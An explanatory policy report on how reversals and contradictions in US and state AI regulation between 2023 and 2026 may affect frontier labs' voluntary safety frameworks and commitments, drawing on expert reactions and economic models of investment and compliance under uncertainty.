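# Inconsistent regulation and the safety commitments of AI labs

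## What do AI labs promise on safety, and how have the rules around them changed?

Frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of their commitments on catastrophic risks, such as models helping people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, are voluntary. Since 2023 they have signed pledges with governments and published their own policies for testing and restricting dangerous models. More recently, the European Union and a few American states have begun to give those policies legal force, while US federal policy has changed direction more than once.

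Many AI safety researchers and policy experts worry that when governments reverse, contradict or improvise rules, labs have less reason to spend money on safety and to keep promises that no law enforces. Others think that uncertainty can make a lab more careful. The dispute depends partly on what the labs promised and what governments did, both of which are fairly well documented.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

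A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability. A lab can therefore plan what to do when its tests find a dangerous capability without having to predict when that will happen.

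OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons risk, High and Critical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the definitions. A model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. A model reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without a human. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, so development should stop if they are missing.

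A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, and conditions for halting development in eight. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it does pause internal training, or hold back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

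Labs make the decisions under their safety frameworks themselves. OpenAI decides whether a test result counts as High and whether a safeguard is good enough. An internal advisory group reviews these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks, vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word. A company that combined its peers' best existing practices would score 54%, three times the current median. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, notes that five leading companies had fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It still judges that the frameworks have "weak teeth",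 because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### The main voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a lab to make. The first large round came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight promises, which the Biden administration published as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. None of the eight promises contained a capability threshold.

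Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The White House called the commitments an "important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, notes that the companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

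Wang and colleagues also checked whether the companies kept the eight promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means no public evidence, and a company could guard its weights well without publishing how, so these scores are a better measure of what outsiders can verify than of what companies do.

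Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight later versions, including version 3.0 of February 2026, in which Anthropic loosened some of its unilateral commitments. The idea spread to the rest of the industry through the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies from three continents signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later. The companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. A few labs had already written a similar commitment to pause into their own policies.

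Many of the frameworks arrived just in time for the Paris summit in February 2025. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from the summit, listed new or revised ones from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. In September 2026, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found twelve frameworks.

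The Seoul signatories kept the right to revise their approach, on condition that they explained the changes publicly. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive document versions from seven companies. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. Among all material changes for which a company had published some account of the revision, 64% were not described well enough for a reader to learn what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. Language models did much of the coding and no second human checked it, but other models reached similar results on a sample. To that extent, the finding that most changes weaken commitments seems fairly solid. The study does not show why the companies made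 the changes, and government policy is only one possible reason.

### The Biden order and its revocation

Government action followed on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose a reporting duty on any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The duty was to be imposed under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Until Commerce set its own definition, the term covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

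Such a company had to give the federal government three kinds of information on a continuing basis:

- its current and planned training activities, with the physical and cyber protections around them
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, along with whatever the company had done in response

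NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether a model could replicate itself. Companies that owned very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

Section 4.2 required labs to share information, but it set no standard that a model had to meet and gave officials no power to block a release. It still went further than the White House commitments, because a lab could not decline to share a bad result.

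Commerce did not propose a permanent version until September 2024, when it published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's questions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. That July, his administration gave its reason in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025): the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", an objection more to what the order might lead to than to what it already required.

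Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 voluntary commitments survived because they were not part of the order. Two agreements also survived, under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. But labs no longer had a general duty to report, so any lab without such an agreement could keep its test results from the federal government. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how the government's own testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, with a new task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

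On 2 June 2026 the federal government again sought early access to models, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order invites companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order. But the new scheme is voluntary and concentrates on cyber capabilities, while the old duty also covered biology and self-replication. In under three years, labs preparing for federal scrutiny of their tests faced first a legal duty, then no general duty, and then a voluntary scheme.

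### Four forms of regulatory inconsistency

The Biden order is an example of inconsistency over time, in which a government adopts a rule and later reverses it. Rules can be inconsistent in three other ways, and a lab may face several of them at once.

Safety rules differ from place to place but have much in common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills, the EU's rules and two voluntary schemes. It reports that by June 2026 Illinois had approved a bill, S.B. 315, that requires frontier developers to use third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test a lab's models or check its safety practices. California and New York had both considered that requirement in 2025 and dropped it. The study also found that all nine texts share four elements: a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk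 mitigation. A lab that does these well has done most of the work needed to follow any of the nine.

*Between agencies.* The order of 2 June 2026 put the National Security Agency in charge of designing a voluntary review of advanced models. Ten days later, while that review was still being designed, another part of the government used export controls, a separate legal power, to bar people who are not US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. This is an imperfect example of inconsistency between agencies, because both measures came from the same administration and officials may have seen no conflict between them. Even so, the measures gave labs different indications of how the government would treat a highly capable model.

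Regulation can be inconsistent in application when officials decide case by case and outsiders cannot see the criteria. The White House finished its framework for reviewing new models by the start of August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Participating labs presumably know more than the public about what reviewers look for. But neither the labs nor the government has to disclose the results, or even whether a review took place, so one lab cannot learn from how officials treated another.

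Inconsistent regulation matters to a firm mainly because it can create regulatory uncertainty, which means the firm cannot predict what the rules will be or how officials will apply them. But rules can be inconsistent without being uncertain. A lab with customers in both Illinois and California faces inconsistent rules on outside evaluation, yet it can read both laws and plan for the stricter one. A single, stable law can also create uncertainty. California requires a developer to publish a justification whenever it makes a "material modification" to its framework, but as Zhu observes, the statute never defines the term.

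Both concepts differ from stringency, which is how demanding a rule is. A country with no AI law and no prospect of one is perfectly predictable, and weak and strict rules alike can stay the same for decades. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It would have been far stricter than S.B. 53, the law he signed a year later, but that would not have made it less predictable. If labs spend little on safety because the law requires little, the remedy is a stronger law. But if they hold back because they cannot predict next year's requirements, a stronger law that the next government repeals might make matters worse.

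In practice, reversals of the rules and changes in their strictness tend to happen together. The revocation of Biden's executive order on AI was both a reversal and a weakening, which makes the effects of each hard to separate. Suppose a lab had cut its testing budget in February 2025. It might have been responding to the lower requirement, or to the discovery that federal requirements do not last. It might also have been responding to neither, since competitors were releasing strong models at the time and a lab can drop a safeguard simply because a rival has none. We couldn't tell which from the date alone.

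### Policy changes from October 2023 to January 2027

The later entries below include a voluntary accord between AI companies and President Trump and a deadline set by his AI task force. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) dates the accord to 29 September in *What's In A Name?*, and Reuters (2026) reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The last entry follows from the November 2026 elections. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. "Preempt" means to override or block state law with federal law or policy.

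| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its duty to report safety tests | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2023 | The US launches its AI Safety Institute | Kraus |
| June 2024 | The EU enacts the AI Act | CSIS |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes S.B. 1047 | CSIS |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden order | Congressional Research Service |
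| Mid-2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Kraus |
| Mid-2025 | Congress considers, then drops, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | CSIS |
| September 2025 | California enacts S.B. 53, on publishing safety frameworks | CSIS |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a similar law | CSIS |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws | CSIS |
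| 1 January 2026 | S.B. 53 takes effect | Zhu |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws | CSIS |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary model review | Congressional Research Service |
| 12 June 2026 | An export control directive restricts access to two Anthropic models | CSIS |
| By end of June 2026 | Illinois approves S.B. 315, with compulsory outside evaluation | CSIS |
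| By early August 2026 | The White House completes its review framework without publishing it | CBS News |
| 29 September 2026 | AI companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump | Arnold & Porter |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House announces a 31 December deadline for six companies to hire outside auditors | Reuters |
| January 2027 | Democrats take control of both houses of Congress | WilmerHale |

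Most of the reversals in this list are federal. The states that have legislated have moved in the same direction, towards requiring labs to publish a safety framework and follow it. The main threat to the stability of those laws is federal attempts to preempt them.

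## What do safety researchers fear from inconsistent rules, and who disagrees?

People who worry that inconsistent regulation will damage AI safety usually fear one of three effects. Labs might spend less on safety because they cannot tell what governments will require. They might drop burdensome promises because they no longer expect the law to bind their rivals. Or they might disclose less about their models because disclosure could lead to arbitrary action against them.

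Each effect would need a different remedy. Even a lenient rule would help labs plan their spending if they could count on it to last. A lab that fears being undercut needs a rule that also binds its competitors, and a lab that fears disclosing information needs limits on what officials can do with it.

### Reactions to the June 2026 order

Much of the public criticism dates from June 2026, when Anthropic responded to the Commerce Department's export controls on Mythos and Fable by withdrawing both models from all users. A source close to the company told CNN that Anthropic at first had only 90 minutes to act, according to Gold's article that month, *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*.

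The experts in Gold's article objected mainly to how the government made its decision. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, accepted that national security requires official discretion but was struck by "the absence of any meaningful process". Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political fundraising group that campaigns for AI safety, wants the government to set safety protocols consistently and fairly. He called the current approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Dozens of security researchers, entrepreneurs and executives signed an open letter asking for a more scientific and transparent process.

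Gold stresses the harm to the American AI industry, which could stagnate or fall behind foreign rivals. Nobody in the article predicts that labs will cut their safety budgets or abandon their commitments. Tillipman comes closest. She warned that governing this way creates the conditions for a catastrophe or abuse, which then brings on the heavy regulation the administration wanted to avoid. But she does not say in the article whether labs would contribute by taking less care.

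Commerce lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London think tank, argued that such volatility confuses markets and harms investors and global safety. One reason it gave is that restrictions on foreign access shut out AI safety institutes in other countries, which weakens the evidence that governments share about dangerous models. That would reduce outside scrutiny, but a permanent ban on foreign access would do so just as surely as an unpredictable one.

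Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who worked on science policy in the Biden White House, had already questioned whether the administration was deregulating AI at all. In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, Nelson (2026) agreed that it had rescinded Biden-era safety policies but thought the label misleading, because it still regulated AI through means such as immigration controls, research funding and investment in private firms. She worried that executive discretion was thereby displacing public accountability. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes her description of this as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement". It adds that a coherent strategy is often hard to find in the rearrangement, and takes the swings of June 2026 as evidence that the US needs a more stable system.

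The June order came five months after Nelson wrote, and it fits her description well. If she is right, it is a mistake to treat labs in this period as simply unregulated, because officials could still do them a great deal of harm even though the labs had few published federal requirements to meet.

### Would labs spend less on safety?

The claim about spending is probably the most intuitive of the three. A lab might prefer to wait before building a testing programme to satisfy one administration, because some of the money would be wasted if the next one dropped the requirement. But it is hard to find a named safety researcher who has made this argument about AI labs. The closest statements come from technology policy analysts and mostly concern other decisions.

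Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute are wary of heavy AI regulation. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* reports their prediction that unexplained export controls will make companies "slow-walk new models". That prediction is about releases, and a lab that delays a release might use the time for more testing, which could even improve safety.

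Another of Chilson's complaints bears more directly on safety. He thinks that an approval process without standards works like a beauty contest, in which companies compete to please the regulator, according to *The Once and Future Fable 3 Fix This Code*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describes something similar in *Leviathan Waking*. He writes that Anthropic had every reason to think it could release Fable, because the executive order signed ten days before the restrictions expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But he concludes that, in practice, every frontier lab now needs explicit government approval.

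If Chilson and Ball are right, a lab has good reason to spend money on its relations with officials, and safety work that officials never notice does little to protect the lab. This seems to us the most plausible version of the spending claim, though neither Chilson nor Ball draws that conclusion. A lab might equally decide that visible safety work is the best way to please the government.

### Would labs drop their promises?

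This concern has a much clearer source, because Anthropic (2026) has said something close to it. When the company announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it named an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three causes of trouble with the old version. The other two were ambiguous test results and safeguards that no company could easily put in place alone. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping with those safeguards by the time models became dangerous enough to need them.

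Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, agree that a lab that slows down alone may simply fall behind less careful rivals. But they fear that other labs will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic offered in exchange. They also point out that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that once one lab lowers its standards, the market gives others across the industry a reason to follow, and that the revocation of Biden's order removed an outside constraint.

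These arguments concern weak or absent rules, not unpredictable ones. Anthropic would have the same reason to drop a promise that its rivals had not made even if everyone knew that the United States would never regulate AI. Unpredictability could make things worse, though Anthropic did not say so, because a law that the next government may repeal gives a lab less assurance that its rivals will stay bound.

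Two critics of the voluntary accord of September 2026 objected to its reliance on self-regulation, and their objections would apply even if the accord stayed unchanged for decades. David Robinson, who had recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in the same article that self-regulation had consistently failed.

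### Would labs disclose less?

Rational Standard's opinion piece *The Cobra Effect Comes for AI* makes the claim about disclosure most bluntly. It argues that Anthropic's heavy investment in audits and openness made it easier to scrutinise than more secretive competitors, and that the government then punished it. It predicts that other labs will conclude they should build in private and "publish nothing that can later be used against you". *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a milder claim. It suggests, as one interpretation, that Anthropic suffered because it had warned the government about its own models, but the author calls the post low-confidence and outside their expertise.

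People who disagree about whether Anthropic's warnings were justified agree that they helped to bring on the government's action. Among the company's critics, Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed the order on what he called fearmongering by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Thierer wrote that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, though he also condemned the order. Their agreement does not mean that labs will give fewer warnings in future.

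Commenters under the LessWrong post argued over this step. One predicted that labs would turn to "shadow development" and "defensive obfuscation" to escape official notice. Another replied that labs had always had this reason to hide and had chosen to be visible anyway, so the order should change their behaviour only if they had failed to foresee how governments would react. A further reply argued that labs depend on investors and on rising revenue from better products, so they would find it expensive to develop in silence until the next administration. We find this last point fairly persuasive for product launches, but less so for test results, which a lab can keep to itself while selling the model.

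A lab might also learn to give in to government demands. The EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the federal government, by earlier sanctioning Anthropic for refusing to allow certain military uses of its models, warned companies to do what it wants or face similar treatment. That pressure would affect a lab's usage restrictions more than its openness.

### Who disagrees?

Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames the labs themselves. He told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that AI companies had spent years stalling any broad regulation, and that "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

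Even if Tegmark is right about the origin of the problem, that doesn't refute any of the three claims, since labs may now respond badly to a situation they helped create. His argument does make it harder to sympathise with a lab that cites the lack of regulation as a reason to weaken a promise. It probably fits some labs and some years better than others. Two days before the June order, Amodei published a call for mandatory testing by outside organisations.

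Others give more weight to competition. Axios attributes the loosening of safeguards mainly to rivalry between labs and between countries, and cites a warning from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that race conditions can lead to reckless decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also says the main reason for the rewrite was flaws in the old policy's design, and denies that a new realisation about regulation prompted it. If competition is the main pressure, more predictable rules would achieve little unless they bound every serious competitor.

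A different objection is that stable rules may be bad ones. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that the field understands AI risks too poorly to settle on detailed requirements, and that premature regulation could be ill-conceived. He compared labs' if-then commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases, learns from and improves. On this view, policymakers should encourage frequent revision.

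Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give an example of how a fixed compute threshold can miss a capable model. California's S.B. 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, partly by spending more computation on each answer. The law would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large developers as companies, perhaps according to how much they spend on research.

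This is a strong argument against freezing technical thresholds, but a weak defence of what happened in June 2026. Ball himself makes the distinction using the Food and Drug Administration, whose judgements change with the science while its procedure stays known. It can refuse a drug only for reasons set out in law, must explain itself in writing and faces appeals. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complained that the June order had none of these safeguards, with no published threshold, no technical finding and no way to contest the decision.

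A law of this kind has broad support. CyberScoop reports that Democratic Senator Mark Warner wants Congress to create a predictable framework for testing and approving models. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, a Substack essay, calls for clear standards under civilian control. Even the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which welcomes the September accord's flexibility, criticizes the accord for leaving companies unsure when the government may intervene.

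Some people in the safety community saw a benefit in the order itself. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, treated it largely as a precedent, since a government willing to block a model with dangerous cyber abilities might also stop a lab from fully automating AI development. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, another LessWrong post, called the result close to the worst possible licensing regime, but saw some good in learning that the government would act at great economic cost.

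### The complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws

Opponents of state AI laws also appeal to consistency. President Trump justified his December 2025 order against those laws by saying that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry, according to KSL. The complaint has some substance. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that two states could count training computation differently, so that the same model falls under the law in one but not the other.

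The usual remedy for a patchwork of state laws is federal preemption. If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, labs would have consistent rules mainly because they would have very few. Many safety advocates oppose preemption on those terms, and it would be yet another reversal for a lab that had prepared to comply with California's law. Advocates have more reason to accept preemption if a strong federal standard replaces the state laws. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposes such a trade. According to the Center for AI Safety, the bill would require independent audits of frontier labs and override local laws on AI development, but not those on deployment.

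Preemption might not produce uniform rules. Gold notes that the White House's March 2026 proposals advise Congress to rely on sector-specific regulators rather than a single rule-making body for AI. Labs could then face rules that differ between federal agencies instead of between states.

### How many researchers share the concern?

Nobody seems to know how widely safety researchers share this concern. A limited search found no survey that asked them or lab staff whether inconsistent rules weaken safety commitments. The available evidence comes from individual statements, many of them from people reacting to one dramatic event, and these people may not be typical.

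The closest survey we found, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), asked roughly 250 AI researchers how society should handle AI systems that might have experiences of their own. On average, they were almost neutral on whether governments should regulate now but agreed that developers should adopt safeguards now. We would not apply these results to catastrophic risks, but they are a reason not to assume that researchers who want safeguards also want laws.

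Statements from lab staff can also be mistaken for complaints about regulation. In October 2026, three researchers whom OpenAI had fired wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". They appear to have meant the company's internal rules, since OpenAI replied that they had broken its clear policies on sensitive information.

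## How could unpredictable rules change what a lab spends on safety?

Without a survey of labs, one way to examine the worry about spending is to ask what a profit-seeking firm would do. Some economic models imply that a firm facing unpredictable rules will put off spending on safety, while others imply that it will spend more than the law turns out to require.

Only two of the models below, the theory of waiting to invest and the theory of vague legal standards, are about uncertainty. The rest concern how strict a rule is, how likely it is, whom it binds, or what rivals and customers do. They are included to show how much of the worry makes sense even without uncertainty. The numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units unless they come from a named paper.

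### Waiting until the rules are clear

A firm that delays spending money it could not recover can still decide never to spend it. The benefit of delaying until it knows more is called the option value of waiting. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck based a general theory of investment on this idea, arguing that firms can rarely undo an investment and never know for sure how it will turn out.

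Suppose a lab is considering a safeguard that costs 100 and that it cannot resell. If a rule requiring the safeguard comes next year, the safeguard is worth 160 to the lab. If no rule comes, it is worth 70, perhaps through a better reputation and fewer accidents. The two outcomes are equally likely, and waiting a year reduces the safeguard's value by 10.

If the lab invests now, the safeguard is worth 115 on average, so the lab gains 15 after paying for it. If it waits and the rule comes, it gains 50, which is 160 minus the forfeited 10 and the cost of 100. If it waits and no rule comes, it doesn't buy the safeguard and its gain is zero. Waiting yields 25 on average, so the lab waits, even though investing now would also be profitable.

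If the lab knew for certain that the safeguard was worth 115, investing now would still yield 15 but waiting would yield only 5, so it would invest now. The lab therefore delays only because of the uncertainty. Even so, it would invest now if delay were expensive enough. For example, if late installation cost 40 more, perhaps because engineers had to rebuild a system already in use, waiting would yield only 5 on average.

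Bernanke (1980) showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that, in general, a firm should invest at once only if delay costs more than the probability that the investment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the example, the mistake would be paying 100 for a safeguard worth 70, a loss of 30. Its probability is one half, so waiting avoids an expected loss of 15. Waiting costs the lab 5 on average, because it loses 10 only if it ends up buying the safeguard.

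Surprisingly, only the possible bad news, that the rule never comes, affects whether the lab should wait. Suppose the safeguard would be worth 200 instead of 160 if the rule came. Investing now would yield 35, but waiting would yield 45, so the lab would still wait. If instead the safeguard were worth 90 without a rule, rather than 70, the two choices would be equally good, and at anything above 90 the lab would invest at once. So under this theory, a lab has no reason to delay safeguards that nearly pay for themselves even without a rule, such as tests that also help it find ordinary faults in its product.

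In Bernanke's own example, investors don't know whether a new energy cartel will last. They can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, and either would earn more than idle cash. They may build neither for a while, because either could turn out to be the wrong kind, and then invest in a burst once the cartel looks permanent. A lab could face a similar choice, since the Biden order covered biological risks and the 2026 scheme concentrates on cyber ones. A lab that was building tests mainly to satisfy officials might put off both biological and cyber tests until it knew which the officials wanted.

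Stokey's *Wait-and-see* (2016) applies the same reasoning to government policy. In her model, firms stop investing while they wait to learn about a single tax change, then take up the projects they had shelved, so much of the investment still happens, only later. This is less reassuring for AI safety than for factories, because a lab may release several new models during the delay.

Bernanke also noted that uncertainty has no effect on investment if nobody expects to learn more soon. If the lab will know nothing new next year, waiting only forfeits 10. This makes it hard to say what repeated policy reversals would do. A lab may sensibly hold off until a particular bill or court case is decided, but it has little to learn by waiting if it expects each administration to undo the last one's rules. It may still spend less in that situation, because a rule that lasts only a few years makes the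 safeguard less valuable.

The example also shows how easily one can confuse uncertainty with expected stringency. With these numbers, the lab invests at once only if it thinks the chance of a rule is above 75%. Suppose it puts the chance at 80%, and then an election cuts this to 20%. The lab will stop investing, and probably never buy the safeguard, because it expects a weaker law. Its uncertainty hasn't changed, since the outcome is as hard to predict at 20% as at 80%.

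On this theory, unpredictable rules are worse for safety than a certain requirement but better than the certainty that there will be none. A lab that was sure no rule would come would never buy the safeguard, because it would lose 30, whereas a lab that faces even odds of a rule buys it half the time, though a year late.

### Vague standards and cautious firms

A firm can wait to see what a future rule will require, but once a vague law is in force, it has to decide how careful to be before it knows how officials or courts will interpret that law. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed that this uncertainty can lead a firm to take too much care or too little.

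Suppose each unit of care costs a firm 1, and the firm pays a fixed penalty if it falls short of the legal standard. If the firm knows the standard is 5 units, it takes 5 units of care, whether the penalty is 6 or 20. Now suppose the standard is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 7 units, and the firm learns what it is only after choosing how much care to take.

| Penalty | Care with a known standard of 5 | Care with a standard anywhere from 3 to 7 |
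|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 units | 7 units |
| 6 | 5 units | None |

Between 3 and 7 units of care, each extra unit costs the firm 1 and cuts the chance of a penalty by 25 percentage points. When the penalty is 20, each of these units saves the firm 5 on average, so it keeps adding care until it is certain to comply. When the penalty is 6, each saves 1.5, which is still more than it costs, but the firm must first buy 3 units that do not reduce its risk. Being certain to comply costs 7 in total, while taking no care costs 6 in penalties, so the firm takes none.

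More uncertainty about the standard can lead a cautious firm to take no care at all. If the penalty is 8 and the standard lies somewhere between 3 and 7, the firm takes 7 units of care to be sure of complying. If the standard could lie anywhere from 1 to 9, being sure would cost 9, so the firm takes no care and pays the penalty of 8 instead. Real firms would probably respond less abruptly, since the sudden change comes partly from assuming that every point in the range is equally likely.

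Calfee and Craswell's general model replaces the fixed penalty with one that depends on the harm. The firm chooses a level x of some harmful activity, so a higher x means less care. L(x) is the harm the activity is expected to cause, and F(x) is the probability that a court will hold the firm liable, in which case it pays for all the harm. At the level of activity that is best for society, the firm's net gain from doing slightly more is:

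(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

Each dash marks the rate at which a quantity rises with x. The first part of the formula is the extra harm the firm expects not to pay for. The second is the extra risk of being liable, multiplied by everything the firm would then have to pay. The firm takes too little care if the first part is larger and too much if the second is.

Uncertainty about the standard gives a firm no reason to take extra care if a liable firm pays only for the harm beyond what the law allowed. The penalty for just missing the standard is then close to zero, so uncertainty can only reduce care. But if a lab could lose the right to sell its best model over a small shortfall, the theory suggests that a vague standard would make the lab more careful.

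Firms may dislike uncertainty even when it does not change how careful they are. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov modelled firms' payoffs and found that a vaguer law makes a firm worse off if penalties grow with the size of the violation, or if officials mainly pursue the worst offenders. For example, suppose the penalty is 2 for every unit of care by which a firm falls short. If the standard is known to be 5, the firm takes 5 units of care and pays no penalty. If the standard could be anywhere between 3 and 7, the firm's best choice is still 5 units, but it now expects to pay 1 in penalties. A lab in this position would have good reason to complain about unpredictable rules, whether or not it had cut its safety spending, so the complaint would not be evidence of a cut.

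Baker and Raskolnikov also found that firms benefit from a vague law when they need approval before they can act and the regulator approves only proposals that comfortably clear the standard. Greater uncertainty makes it more likely that the regulator will settle on a very lenient standard, which helps the firm. It also makes a very demanding standard more likely, but that doesn't hurt the firm, since the regulator would have refused its proposal anyway. If Ball is right that frontier labs now need the government's approval in practice, labs might want clear criteria less than one would expect.

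### Self-regulation to forestall a law

A lab may also try to influence the rules by adopting a safeguard so that legislators feel less need to require one. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in 2000, with pollution as their main application. In their model, people who want regulation must pay to organise and lobby for it. Firms move first, and can voluntarily restrain themselves enough that lobbying is no longer worthwhile.

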